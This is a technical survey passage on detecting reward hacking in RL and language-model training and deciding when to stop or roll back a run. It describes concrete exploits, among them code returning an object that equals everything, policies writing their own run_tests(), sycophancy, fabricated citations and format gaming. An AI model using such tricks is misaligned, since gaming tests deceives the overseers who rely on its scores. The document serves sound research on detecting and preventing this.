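If a policy has earned its score honestly, reformatting its answer should not change the score much. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into a test. For each answer, a program writes five versions with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. The developer then calculates

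G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where each Δ is the original score minus the average score of the altered versions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test flags the answer if G exceeds 0.6, a threshold that Akter and colleagues tuned on human labels.

In the paper's example of a legitimate answer, changing the format lowers the score by 0.08 and changing the content lowers it by 0.15, so G is 0.35. The formula breaks down on the paper's example of a gamed answer. Changing the format lowers the score by 0.31, but changing the content raises it by 0.12, so G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6, although the paper states that G lies between 0 and 1. If changing the content had raised the score by 0.4, G would be negative and the test would pass an even more suspicious answer. Treating negative changes as zero would fix this.

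A paraphrase is also an odd test of content, because it should preserve the meaning. A fair judge would give it about the same score as the original, so Δ_content could be close to zero for an honest answer too.

Akter and colleagues combined the test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings and one that looks for invalid reasoning behind correct answers. They report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 human-labelled examples. At their gaming rate of 17%, about 171 of every 1,000 answers would be gamed, and the detectors would catch 134 of those and wrongly flag 47 others. The reported precision and recall equal the best of the paper's eight combinations of task and judge. The average over all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall.

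The perturbation test caught 76% of the cases that depended on format, but only 14% of confident hallucinations, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of fabricated citations. The correlation tracker caught between 67% and 71% of each of the last three kinds.

The tracker is also the source of the reported early warning, a median of three checkpoints in runs of ten. It raises an alarm when the correlation falls by more than two standard deviations beyond its normal variation. In runs with GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61, and the alarm came at checkpoint 4. With a Llama judge it came at checkpoint 3. Three things make this less useful for stopping than it sounds:

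- The warning time runs until people prefer the policy's answers less than half the time. A policy whose win rate had fallen from 60% to 52% would be past its best, but that decline would not yet count.
- The paper's protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them, so a developer who followed it would have missed both of these.
- The paper describes monitoring without new human labels after calibration, but a correlation with human ratings requires human ratings of the current policy's answers.

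In simulated control tasks and games, the equivalent test changes the physics slightly. The greenhouse engineer could vary the ventilation rate in her dynamics model by a few percent and see whether a policy's predicted return collapses. A collapse would show that the policy relies on a narrow quirk of the model. The test would miss an error that every variant shared, such as the prediction that shut vents are harmless. Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 labelled episodes of this kind, but several of the detectors behind these figures compare the proxy with the true reward, which the engineer doesn't have.

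The detectors may be more useful for fixing training than for deciding when to stop it. When Akter and colleagues responded to alarms by penalizing exploitative formatting, varying the judge or filtering the data, the human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%.

### What the policy knows about its tests

A policy may learn how to fool its tests before it starts doing so. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this knowledge, which they call PRIME, in language models trained to write programs. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. In one, a program could return an object that compares as equal to everything and so matches any expected answer. A complete test suite supplied the gold score.

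At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones, and asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept the program, and what weakness in the tests the program exploited. Two language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which the policy scored at least 4 on all three questions.

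The table shows the order of events in the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

| Training step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | The policy begins to recognize whether a program is correct |
| 47 | It begins to predict what the tests will accept |
| About 100 | The gold pass rate peaks at 49% |
| 103 | The policy begins to explain how to exploit the tests |
| 124 | The PRIME score passes 0.35 |
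| 164 | At least a quarter of its programs are hacks, and the rate stays there |

The PRIME score therefore gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking. It also added information that the current hack rate didn't contain. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were hacks, the hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low score and 37% for those with a high score.

The alarm came too late to serve as a stopping signal, though. The gold pass rate had peaked about 24 steps earlier, and it eventually fell to 12%. Part of the early decline came from programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. Beigi and colleagues did not count these programs as hacks, but the programs still lowered the true objective. The ability to explain exploits appeared close to the peak, at step 103, but a developer would have needed the gold scores to know to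 watch this component.

A high PRIME score also doesn't mean the policy is misbehaving. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed reward with the gold reward at about step 180, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. A developer who relied on the score would have stopped a run that was recovering. The policy's knowledge of how to hack was still dangerous, because hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps after they restored the flawed reward, compared with 164 the first time.

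A good code reviewer can also explain why a bad program passes a test. A more capable model might score highly before training starts, and the signal would then have nothing to detect.

Beigi and colleagues found the same three abilities in the model's internal activations a few steps earlier, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. They identified the activation patterns using a checkpoint from step 200, when hacking was already common, and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. A developer in the middle of her first run has no such checkpoint, so she would have to use patterns from another run, which might not apply to hers.

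### What each signal needs

The table compares what a developer needs to compute each signal with the evidence that researchers used to test or calibrate it.

| Signal | Needed at each checkpoint | Evidence behind it | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap | Rubrics and the policy's probabilities | Rewards from a panel of frontier models | Harm that the rubric doesn't mention |
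| Cluster Separation Index | InfoRM and starting answers | GPT-4's labels of overoptimized answers | A gradual drift |
| Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion | InfoRM and starting answers | GPT-4's labels and win rates | Harmful answers that look ordinary |
| Perturbation test | The training judge and edited answers | Human labels of gamed answers | Fabrication and flattery |
| PRIME score | Known hacks and two grading models | Gold test results | Losses that come before open hacking |

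The self-internalization gap is the easiest to use in a new run, because the developer looks for its peak instead of setting a threshold. The perturbation test and the PRIME score need examples that people or complete tests have already checked. The Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion uses a statistical test to identify unusual answers, but the developer still has to decide how many are too many. The natural way is to look at earlier runs in which she knows when the true objective began to fall.

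Calibration of this kind still requires ground truth, but at an earlier stage. That can save a lot of money if one set of labels serves many later runs. However, even if a threshold gave a timely warning in all ten of a developer's earlier runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. That figure also assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones, as do forecasts made before training. A new reward model, a more capable policy or an unfamiliar kind of exploit could make that assumption false, and the warning signal might still look normal.

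## How often must an expensive true check be run?

Warning signs need to be calibrated against true quality, so a developer may prefer to pay for a few direct checks during the run. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such checks in *Rubric Dropout*, where they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with rubrics and used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, and both the training judge and a gold judge graded the answers. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

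The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues note that the gold judge "is not ground truth". A constant bias in its scores wouldn't matter, but a bias that grew as the policy changed could make the gold score fall even if true quality didn't.

A similar run on science questions went through its 29,418 training prompts about 1.3 times in 600 steps, or about 64 prompts per step. With 16 answers to each prompt, the training judge grades about 20,000 answers in the 20 steps between checks. Grading 1,000 answers for a check at 20 times the price costs about the same, if the texts are equally long, so checking every 20 steps roughly doubles the grading bill.

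### How many answers does one check need?

Suppose that the gold judge simply passes or fails each answer. To compare two checkpoints with true pass rates p₁ and p₂, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a fall from 31.2% to 28.2%, n is about 3,600. With 1,000 separate prompts for each checkpoint, the chance of detecting the fall would be only about 31%.

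Giving both checkpoints the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts required, because a hard prompt then lowers both scores. If the two checkpoints' results have a correlation of ρ across prompts, the required number is multiplied by about 1 − ρ, which gives about 730 prompts for ρ = 0.8 and about 1,800 for ρ = 0.5. Real rubric scores are fractions, which vary less than passes and failures with the same average, so the true requirement is probably lower. However, the 31.2% is the highest of about 30 noisy scores, so the real fall is probably smaller than three points, which raises the requirement.

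The size of the fall matters most. If the gold score lost three points evenly over 260 steps, two neighbouring checks would differ by about 0.23 points, and detecting that difference would take some 120,000 shared prompts. Comparing each check with the one before it is therefore impractical in this run, and the developer should compare checkpoints that are further apart.

She could also check less often and grade more answers each time. If she checked every 100 steps, she could grade 5,000 answers per check instead of 1,000 on the same budget, and the nearest tested checkpoint would be at most 50 steps from the peak. At the average rate of decline, being 50 steps away lowers the score by about 0.6 points. In the science run, the gold score fell 21.5 points in about 400 steps, so stopping 50 steps late would lower it by 2.7 points. About 80 answers per checkpoint would be enough to detect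 the whole fall, even without shared prompts. Smaller, more frequent checks are therefore better suited to steeper declines.

### Stopping after k declines

*EvalStop* stops a run after k consecutive declines. In simulation with k = 2, it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct. A simpler rule that stopped every run at 65% of its length would have ended about 65% of the healthy ones.

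The simulated healthy runs are easy to recognize because they keep rising until the end. Suppose instead that the true score is flat and each check has independent noise. Any three successive scores are then equally likely to come in any of six orders, only one of which is a double decline, so the rule has a 1/6 chance of being triggered by any given three checks. On average, it would fire at about the eighth check, and the probability that it would fire within 30 checks is 99.5%. Requiring three declines in a row reduces that probability to about 64%.

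Neither grading more answers nor using shared prompts helps on a flat curve. The rule depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the declines, and any remaining noise still makes that order random. Stopping on a truly flat curve doesn't harm the policy. But if the score is rising slowly, by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation per check, three successive scores still decline in order about 12% of the time. The rule would then probably end a run that could still have improved a lot.

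Check frequency had a large effect in the simulation. The table shows how much *EvalStop* with k = 2 reduced the average time to complete a job, including waiting for processors.

| Share of a run between checks | Reduction in completion time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 22.8% |
| 10% | 11.6% |
| 15% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 0.1% |

The rule stops a run about k check intervals after the peak. The simulated peaks came between 55% and 75% of the way through a run, so with checks at 60%, 80% and 100%, the second decline usually arrives when the run is over. For the same reason, k = 4 stopped almost no runs when checks came every 15% of a run. With k = 1, the rule reacts faster, but it stopped 127 jobs in a workload with only about 96 hacking runs.

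The rule also performed worse when the checks were noisier. The simulated falls were between 0.10 and 0.30. When the noise in each check had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule caught 89% of the hacking runs and stopped 7% of the healthy ones. When the standard deviation was 0.12, it caught 70% and stopped 14%. A developer who checks more often on a fixed budget gets noisier checks, and the frequency test did not account for that added noise.

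### Tests that allow repeated looks

A rule that accounts for the size of a decline avoids some of these false alarms, but the error rate of an ordinary significance test holds only if the developer tests once. If she made 30 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing had changed, she would get at least one false alarm 79% of the time. The false-alarm rate also rises if she keeps adding prompts to a single comparison until the result looks significant. If she tests ten times, at equal intervals as she adds prompts, the rate is about 19%.

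The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With 30 checks, each gets 0.17%, and the number of shared prompts needed to detect the three-point fall rises from 730 to about 1,470.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let the developer look after every answer. One version works like a bet that the current checkpoint is worse than an earlier reference checkpoint:

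1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Give both checkpoints a fresh prompt and have the gold judge grade both answers.
3. If only the reference passes, multiply the stake by 1.36. If only the current checkpoint passes, multiply it by 0.64. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Stop training if the stake reaches 20.

If the checkpoints are equally good, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the bet is fair. A fair bet that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the developer looks. In general, the multiplier is 2q when the reference wins a split result and 2(1 − q) when it loses, where q is the share of split results she expects the reference to win. A fall from 31.2% to 28.2% with a correlation of 0.8 gives q ≈ 0.68.

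With a fall of that size, the stake would reach 20 after just under 600 prompts on average. A one-sided, fixed-sample test would need about 570 and would miss the fall one time in five. The sequential test can continue until it finds the fall, and it ends sooner if the fall is steeper.

The developer can carry the stake over from one checkpoint to the next, so that evidence of a slow decline builds up across checks. The guarantee then holds only if she uses fresh prompts at each check and chooses the reference before the test begins. If she picks the reference because it scored highest on the same prompts, selection bias makes later checkpoints look worse than they are. Carrying the stake over also means that if the policy improves at first, the stake shrinks towards zero and a later decline takes longer to show.

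### Adding many cheap scores to a few true ones

The training judge's scores are biased, but they still carry some information about which answers are better. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to get valid confidence intervals from a few true labels and many predictions, whatever model made the predictions.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply this to the difference between two systems, which could be two checkpoints. Let Ȳ be the average gold difference on L prompts with gold scores, F̄_L the average proxy difference on those same prompts, and F̄_U the average proxy difference on U other prompts. The estimate is

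δ̂ = Ȳ − λ(F̄_L − F̄_U).

For example, suppose that on 500 prompts the new checkpoint scores 2 points worse under the gold judge but 5 points better under the proxy. On 10,000 other prompts, it scores 4 points better under the proxy. The 500 prompts apparently favored the new checkpoint slightly, so with λ = 1 the estimate becomes −2 − (5 − 4) = −3. If the proxy overrated the new checkpoint by another 10 points on every prompt, the estimate wouldn't change, because F̄_L and F̄_U would both rise by 10.

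The weight λ, which *PPI++* (2023) introduced, controls how much the proxy counts. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only gold scores. The best choice is the covariance of the gold and proxy differences, divided by (1 + L/U) times the variance of the proxy differences. The variance of the estimate is then

Var(δ̂) = [Var(gold difference)/L] · [1 − r²U/(L + U)],

where r is the correlation between gold and proxy differences across prompts. When U is much larger than L, the method saves a share r² of the gold labels. With r = 0.5, the 730 prompts become about 550. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for estimating an average, and finds that the formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 labels.

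Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of human ratings from WMT, a yearly machine-translation contest. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 translations with human scores and 800 without. The combined test detected real differences more often than human scores alone. Nominal 95% intervals based only on a language-model judge contained the true difference about 30% of the time, compared with close to 95% for the combined method. In separate simulations with small samples, the standard version of the test too often reported a difference where there was none. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance can produce, made this error less often.

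Their results also suggest that the correlation of 0.8 assumed above may be too high. Using different source texts for the two systems raised the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. If the two systems' scores are equally variable, these increases correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Two checkpoints from one run should be more alike than two competing translation systems, but a developer ought to measure the correlation before setting the sample size.

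The training judge could probably save little in the medical run. At step 600, it passed 87.7% of the criteria, while the gold judge passed 48.7%. The training judge passed 41.5% that the gold judge rejected, and the reverse happened for 2.5%. These figures give a correlation of about 0.21 between their verdicts, and its square is below 0.05. For the science run, the correlation is about 0.32 and its square 0.10. These correlations are for verdicts on single criteria, and those for whole scores could differ. Still, a judge that passes nearly everything can't do much to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The method is likely to save least late in training, when the policy has learned to satisfy the training judge.

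Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can save more than half of the true labels. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. A developer training one of the strongest models may have no judge more accurate than the model, so she should plan on collecting at least half of the true labels.

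She can also choose which answers get a gold score. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) concentrates gold labels where the predictors leave the most uncertainty. It chooses the predictors and the labels under one budget, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

The greenhouse engineer can't use the basic method directly. It needs a large set of real, unlabeled cases, but her dynamics model generates both the weeks and their returns. *PERRY* (2025) develops a separate method for this kind of data.

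### Which checkpoint to try next

If each true check takes a week in a greenhouse, an engineer may have only a handful of checks for dozens of checkpoints. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts with an estimate for each candidate policy, made from logged data with fitted Q-evaluation. It then runs one policy at a time and uses each result to update the estimates for all the candidates.

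The method assumes that policies that act alike earn similar returns. It measures the distance d between two policies as the average difference between their actions in recorded states, and sets the covariance of their values to

K(π₁, π₂) = σ² exp(−d/l),

where σ² is the variance of the policies' values and l controls how quickly the similarity fades. Suppose the engineer's uncertainty about each checkpoint has a standard deviation of 10 euros, and a week's result has noise of 8 euros. If a checkpoint earns 10 euros more than expected, its estimate rises by 10 × 100/(100 + 64), or 6.1 euros. A neighbouring checkpoint with a correlation of 0.9 gains 5.5 euros, and a very different one with a correlation of 0.2 gains 1.2.

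The next policy to test is the one with the highest value of

m_k + √(βΣ_kk),

where m_k is the current estimate for policy k, Σ_kk is its variance, and β sets the taste for exploration. The second term favours policies that the engineer knows little about. When the tests run out, she installs the policy with the highest m_k.

Konyushkova and colleagues tried this active method on 16 simulated tasks, with 50 or 200 candidate policies for each. On the robot manipulation tasks, its regret fell within 100 episodes to less than half that of selecting a policy from logged data alone. Testing all policies equally often, without the logged estimates, did worse than using the log alone at the budgets they tried. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 hardly affected the active method, because the larger set was about as diverse as the smaller one.

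They also used the model to choose among 69 checkpoints of a policy that stacks objects with a real robot arm. Based on earlier tests of 36 policies, the model selected five checkpoints, and all five beat the existing choice, by about 1.6% to 5%. The best checkpoint came only 20,000 steps before the existing choice (step 983,000 versus 1,003,000), so part of the 5% may be noise. They also didn't test any randomly chosen checkpoints, which might have done just as well.

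The similarity assumption is weakest when a small change in actions has large effects, as in the insulin example from Laidlaw and colleagues. A checkpoint that differs only by shutting the vents on hot afternoons would look almost identical to its neighbours, because those afternoons are a small part of the records. The exploration term, by contrast, favours unusual policies, which may be the most likely to damage the crop. In these experiments, the researchers relied on the hardware to enforce safety limits.

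### A win-rate threshold

Some methods build a stopping check into the training loop. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) alternate between training a policy with DPO and updating its reward model. Within each round, they save a checkpoint every 50 steps and compare it with the previous round's policy on 2,000 fixed prompts. They keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate, but if that rate is below 60%, they stop and return to the previous policy.

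In a four-round test, the rule triggered at the right time. The last column shows win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.

| Round | Win rate over previous policy | AlpacaEval-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

However, the same reward model supplies the training signal and determines the wins, so this is a proxy check. In round 4, the new policy still won by a clear margin under this model, while the outside score fell by 4.6 points. A rule that stopped only when the new policy no longer won would have continued training. The 60% threshold works here because it requires a large gain under a reward model that overstates gains. Shi and colleagues based the threshold on the first round's win rate and report only one such run. With a reward model that overstates gains more, the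 win rate might stay above 60% throughout a decline in the outside score.

### Going back to the best checkpoint

If the developer saves checkpoints, a late alarm wastes computing time but doesn't have to make the final model worse, because she can end the run and go back to the checkpoint with the best true score. This is called rollback, and *EvalStop* and Mutual-Taught both depend on it.

Results from Yang and colleagues show how much rollback can recover. Their own remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step so that the policy can't depend on any one criterion. The table shows gold scores with and without dropout, which left out about half of the criteria in these runs.

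| Run | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the peak. On science questions, going back to the best checkpoint of the run without dropout would have given 67.5%, about 10 points more than continuing to train with dropout. Selection bias makes the best-checkpoint figures slightly too high, but by far less than 10 points.

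Rollback also lets the developer leave most true checks until training is over. With 30 saved checkpoints, she could first grade every fifth one, then use her remaining checks on the checkpoints around the best of those. This finds the right region if the true score has a single broad peak. During training, she needs only enough checks to avoid running hundreds of useless steps.

A stopping step from an earlier run may not suit a new one, so it can't safely replace the checks. Training runs vary even with identical settings. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the medical data with the same dropout rate, and the late gold scores averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, a difference as large as the whole decline in their main run. HedgeTune needs only a one-time calibration because best-of-n leaves the underlying policy unchanged.

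## Does a stopping point found for one optimizer hold for a stronger one?

Checking the true objective costs less on a small model than on a large one, so a developer might find where the true score peaks in the small model's run and stop the large model's run at the same point. Whether this works depends partly on whether she records that point as a number of update steps, a KL divergence, a proxy score or a number of candidates. Each measure carries over only if certain other things stay the same.

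### Update steps

A stopping point measured in steps holds for a stronger optimizer only if each step does the same amount of optimization in both runs. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This makes sense if each step moves the policy a similar distance in a similar direction, because KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the total distance moved. If the policy reaches 4 nats after 100 steps, it reaches about 16 after 200.

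Suppose true reward in the first run peaked at step 100, at a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the developer doubles the learning rate for the next run, so each step moves the policy twice as far. The new run reaches 4 nats at step 50 and 16 nats at step 100. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, a policy at four times the peak's divergence has lost about 39% of the peak gain.

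The batch size and any cap on each update also affect how far a step moves the policy. So does the planned length of the run, because many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve. At step 100, the rate is half its maximum in a 200-step run but about 85% of it in a 400-step run. Policy size matters too. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, after the same number of steps, a policy with 6 billion parameters had diverged less than one with 1.2 billion.

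### KL divergence

A KL budget avoids most of these problems, and in the 2022 experiments it carried over well between policy sizes. When Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same reward model, the gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less.

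Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but they found that policy size did not change the shape of the curve. Later researchers have relied on this result. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it to justify its choice of policy. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they acknowledged that a wider range might show a trend.

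The KL divergence budget did not carry over between optimizers. Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. By the usual formula, doubling the number of best-of-n candidates adds at most 0.69 nats, while doubling the number of training steps roughly quadruples the divergence. Training can also use up the budget on changes to the policy that don't affect the reward. A budget set using best-of-n would therefore stop reinforcement learning too early, and one set using reinforcement learning would let best-of-n run far past its peak.

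A stronger optimizer can also do harm within a small divergence limit if it concentrates its changes on the prompts where the tests can be exploited. Suppose a coding model can pass the tests with incorrect code on 1% of its prompts, and at first does so once in a thousand tries on those prompts. A new policy always does so on those prompts and behaves as before on the rest. Its divergence from the original is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on the vulnerable prompts but only 0.07 nats averaged over all prompts. By comparison, choosing the better of two candidates produces a divergence of up to 0.19 nats. A weaker optimizer might reach the same 0.07 nats through harmless changes of wording, so a limit that was safe for it may not be safe for the stronger one.

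The reward model has to stay the same as well, since one trained on more comparisons can support a larger budget, as Aouad and colleagues argue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if a developer retrains the reward model during the run. Over k rounds of equal length covering a total distance d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score would rise by

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

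The peak is then k times as far from the start as with a single round, so each round can cover the same distance. Three rounds could cover three times the distance, which is nine times the KL divergence. This assumes that α and β don't change between rounds and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### Proxy score

Proxy score is a better measure than KL divergence for comparing optimizers because they all maximize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike than when plotted against KL divergence, though they still differed. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it eventually peaked at a higher gold score. A proxy-score limit taken from best-of-n would probably have stopped reinforcement learning too early.

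The scores must also be on the same scale, because a raw score of 2 may mean different things for two reward models. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled them using validation data.

Policies can earn the same proxy score from the same evaluator and still differ in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak verifier. All three ended with similar rewards from the verifier, but the panel of frontier models gave the larger policies higher scores. A developer who stopped training the largest policy at the proxy score where the smallest one peaked might therefore miss real improvement.

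### Number of candidates

For best-of-n, a stopping point set as a number of candidates carries over only if the starting policy, the proxy and the mix of prompts stay the same. Best-of-n selects the sampled answer that the proxy scores highest, and a different policy produces different top-scoring answers.

Suppose a weak policy produces a bad answer that gets the proxy's top score once in 1,000 tries, while a stronger policy does so once in 50. With ten candidates, the highest-scoring answer is a bad one 1% of the time for the weak policy and 18% of the time for the strong one. The weak policy would need about 200 candidates to reach 18%. The opposite can also happen if the stronger policy produces more good answers and fewer bad ones that the proxy overrates.

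### When a stronger policy finds a different route

All of these units work best when the stronger optimizer follows much the same route as the weaker one, only faster. If it is twice as fast, the true objective peaks after half as many steps but at the same KL divergence and proxy score. If it finds a new way to raise the proxy, the earlier run may be no help in predicting when the true objective will fall.

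In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. They varied model size, training time, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Optimizing the proxy hurt the true objective for five of the nine rewards, and in four cases they found a threshold at which the agent's behaviour changed abruptly and true reward dropped sharply.

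In one example, an agent controlled a car joining a highway and received a reward for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller models merged into the traffic, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never got through. Testing only the smaller models would not have revealed this change, and Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating a trend can miss the threshold at which behavior changes.

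This doesn't contradict the finding that two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned language models that already wrote competent answers, and considered them too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for more capable systems.

### Tests with newer models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the clearest recent test of the effect of policy size. They used a form of DPO to train Qwen3 models to write stories. At each update, the current policy generated two stories and a judge picked the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained to predict votes on Reddit stories, provided the gold ratings.

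With a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, larger policies peaked earlier. Policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. A developer who stopped the 8-billion-parameter policy at the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's peak would have trained it more than 300 steps too long. In one comparison, the 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501 by step 460. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would pick the earlier checkpoint's story over the later one's about 85% of the time.

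With a judge of the same size that gave only its verdict, the policies no longer peaked early. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 420 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at step 450. The reasoning judge was more accurate than the verdict-only judge on fixed pairs of stories, so a developer could not have told from accuracy on a fixed test that the reasoning judge needed an earlier stop.

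The exact steps are uncertain because Raychev and colleagues did not average over repeated runs. The gold judge, like the training judge that appeared safer, gives only a verdict, so the two may share preferences. Another model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and picked the one from training with the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, close to a tie. In one run with the verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. The researchers' records of KL divergence are too incomplete to show whether the policies peaked at the same distance.

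Mahmoud and colleagues' results show no such trend with size. The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. Step 400 was the last checkpoint of the largest policy's run, so its reward might have peaked later if training had continued. Each size had only one run.

Letting a policy reason before it answers can also make it exploit a flawed reward sooner. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test with a fake reward that models could exploit by using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned first did this sooner than models that didn't, though both ended up doing it almost all the time. Beigi and colleagues noticed that larger models trained on flawed rewards began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it.

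More capable models don't always exploit tests more, however. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, though even the strongest had one. Weak models did almost as well on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, partly because they wrote brittle code for individual features. The benchmark measures finished models, so it doesn't show how long a developer can safely train one. But it suggests why a stronger policy may peak later, since it is better at making the real improvements that a flawed test also rewards.

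### Forecasting the start of reward hacking

Since neither size nor accuracy gives a simple correction, a developer could try to predict each run separately. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) do this with a simulator that learns from small runs. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step where at least half of the policy's answers are hacks.

The main test used 992 programming problems from LeetCode. Each prompt named the function that would check the program, run_tests(), but didn't include its code. A policy could earn the full reward by solving the problem or by writing its own run_tests() that its program passed. A detector labelled each answer "correct", "hack" or "other".

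SimHack doesn't simulate the neural network. It keeps the probability of each label for each problem and repeats these steps:

1. Choose the problems that the training recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw labels for the planned number of answers to each problem.
3. Use the rewards for those answers to update the probabilities for every problem.

The update works on the logarithm of the odds. For each problem, let Δ be how much training has so far changed the log-odds of a hack relative to "other", with a second such number for correct answers. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

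Δ_new = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b),

where ρ follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Both A and b depend on the sampled answers, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking likelier on others. For example, a policy might start a problem with 10% correct answers, 1% hacks and 89% other. If Δ reaches 1 for correct answers and 2 for hacks, the shares become 22%, 6% and 72%.

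Deng and colleagues fitted A and b to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter version. For each forecast, they simulated 100 runs using the larger model's label probabilities from before training, and compared the median onset with that of real runs not used to fit the simulator. The table also shows the error from using five real runs of the target recipe to predict five others.

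| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, version 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, version 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 answers per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
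| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

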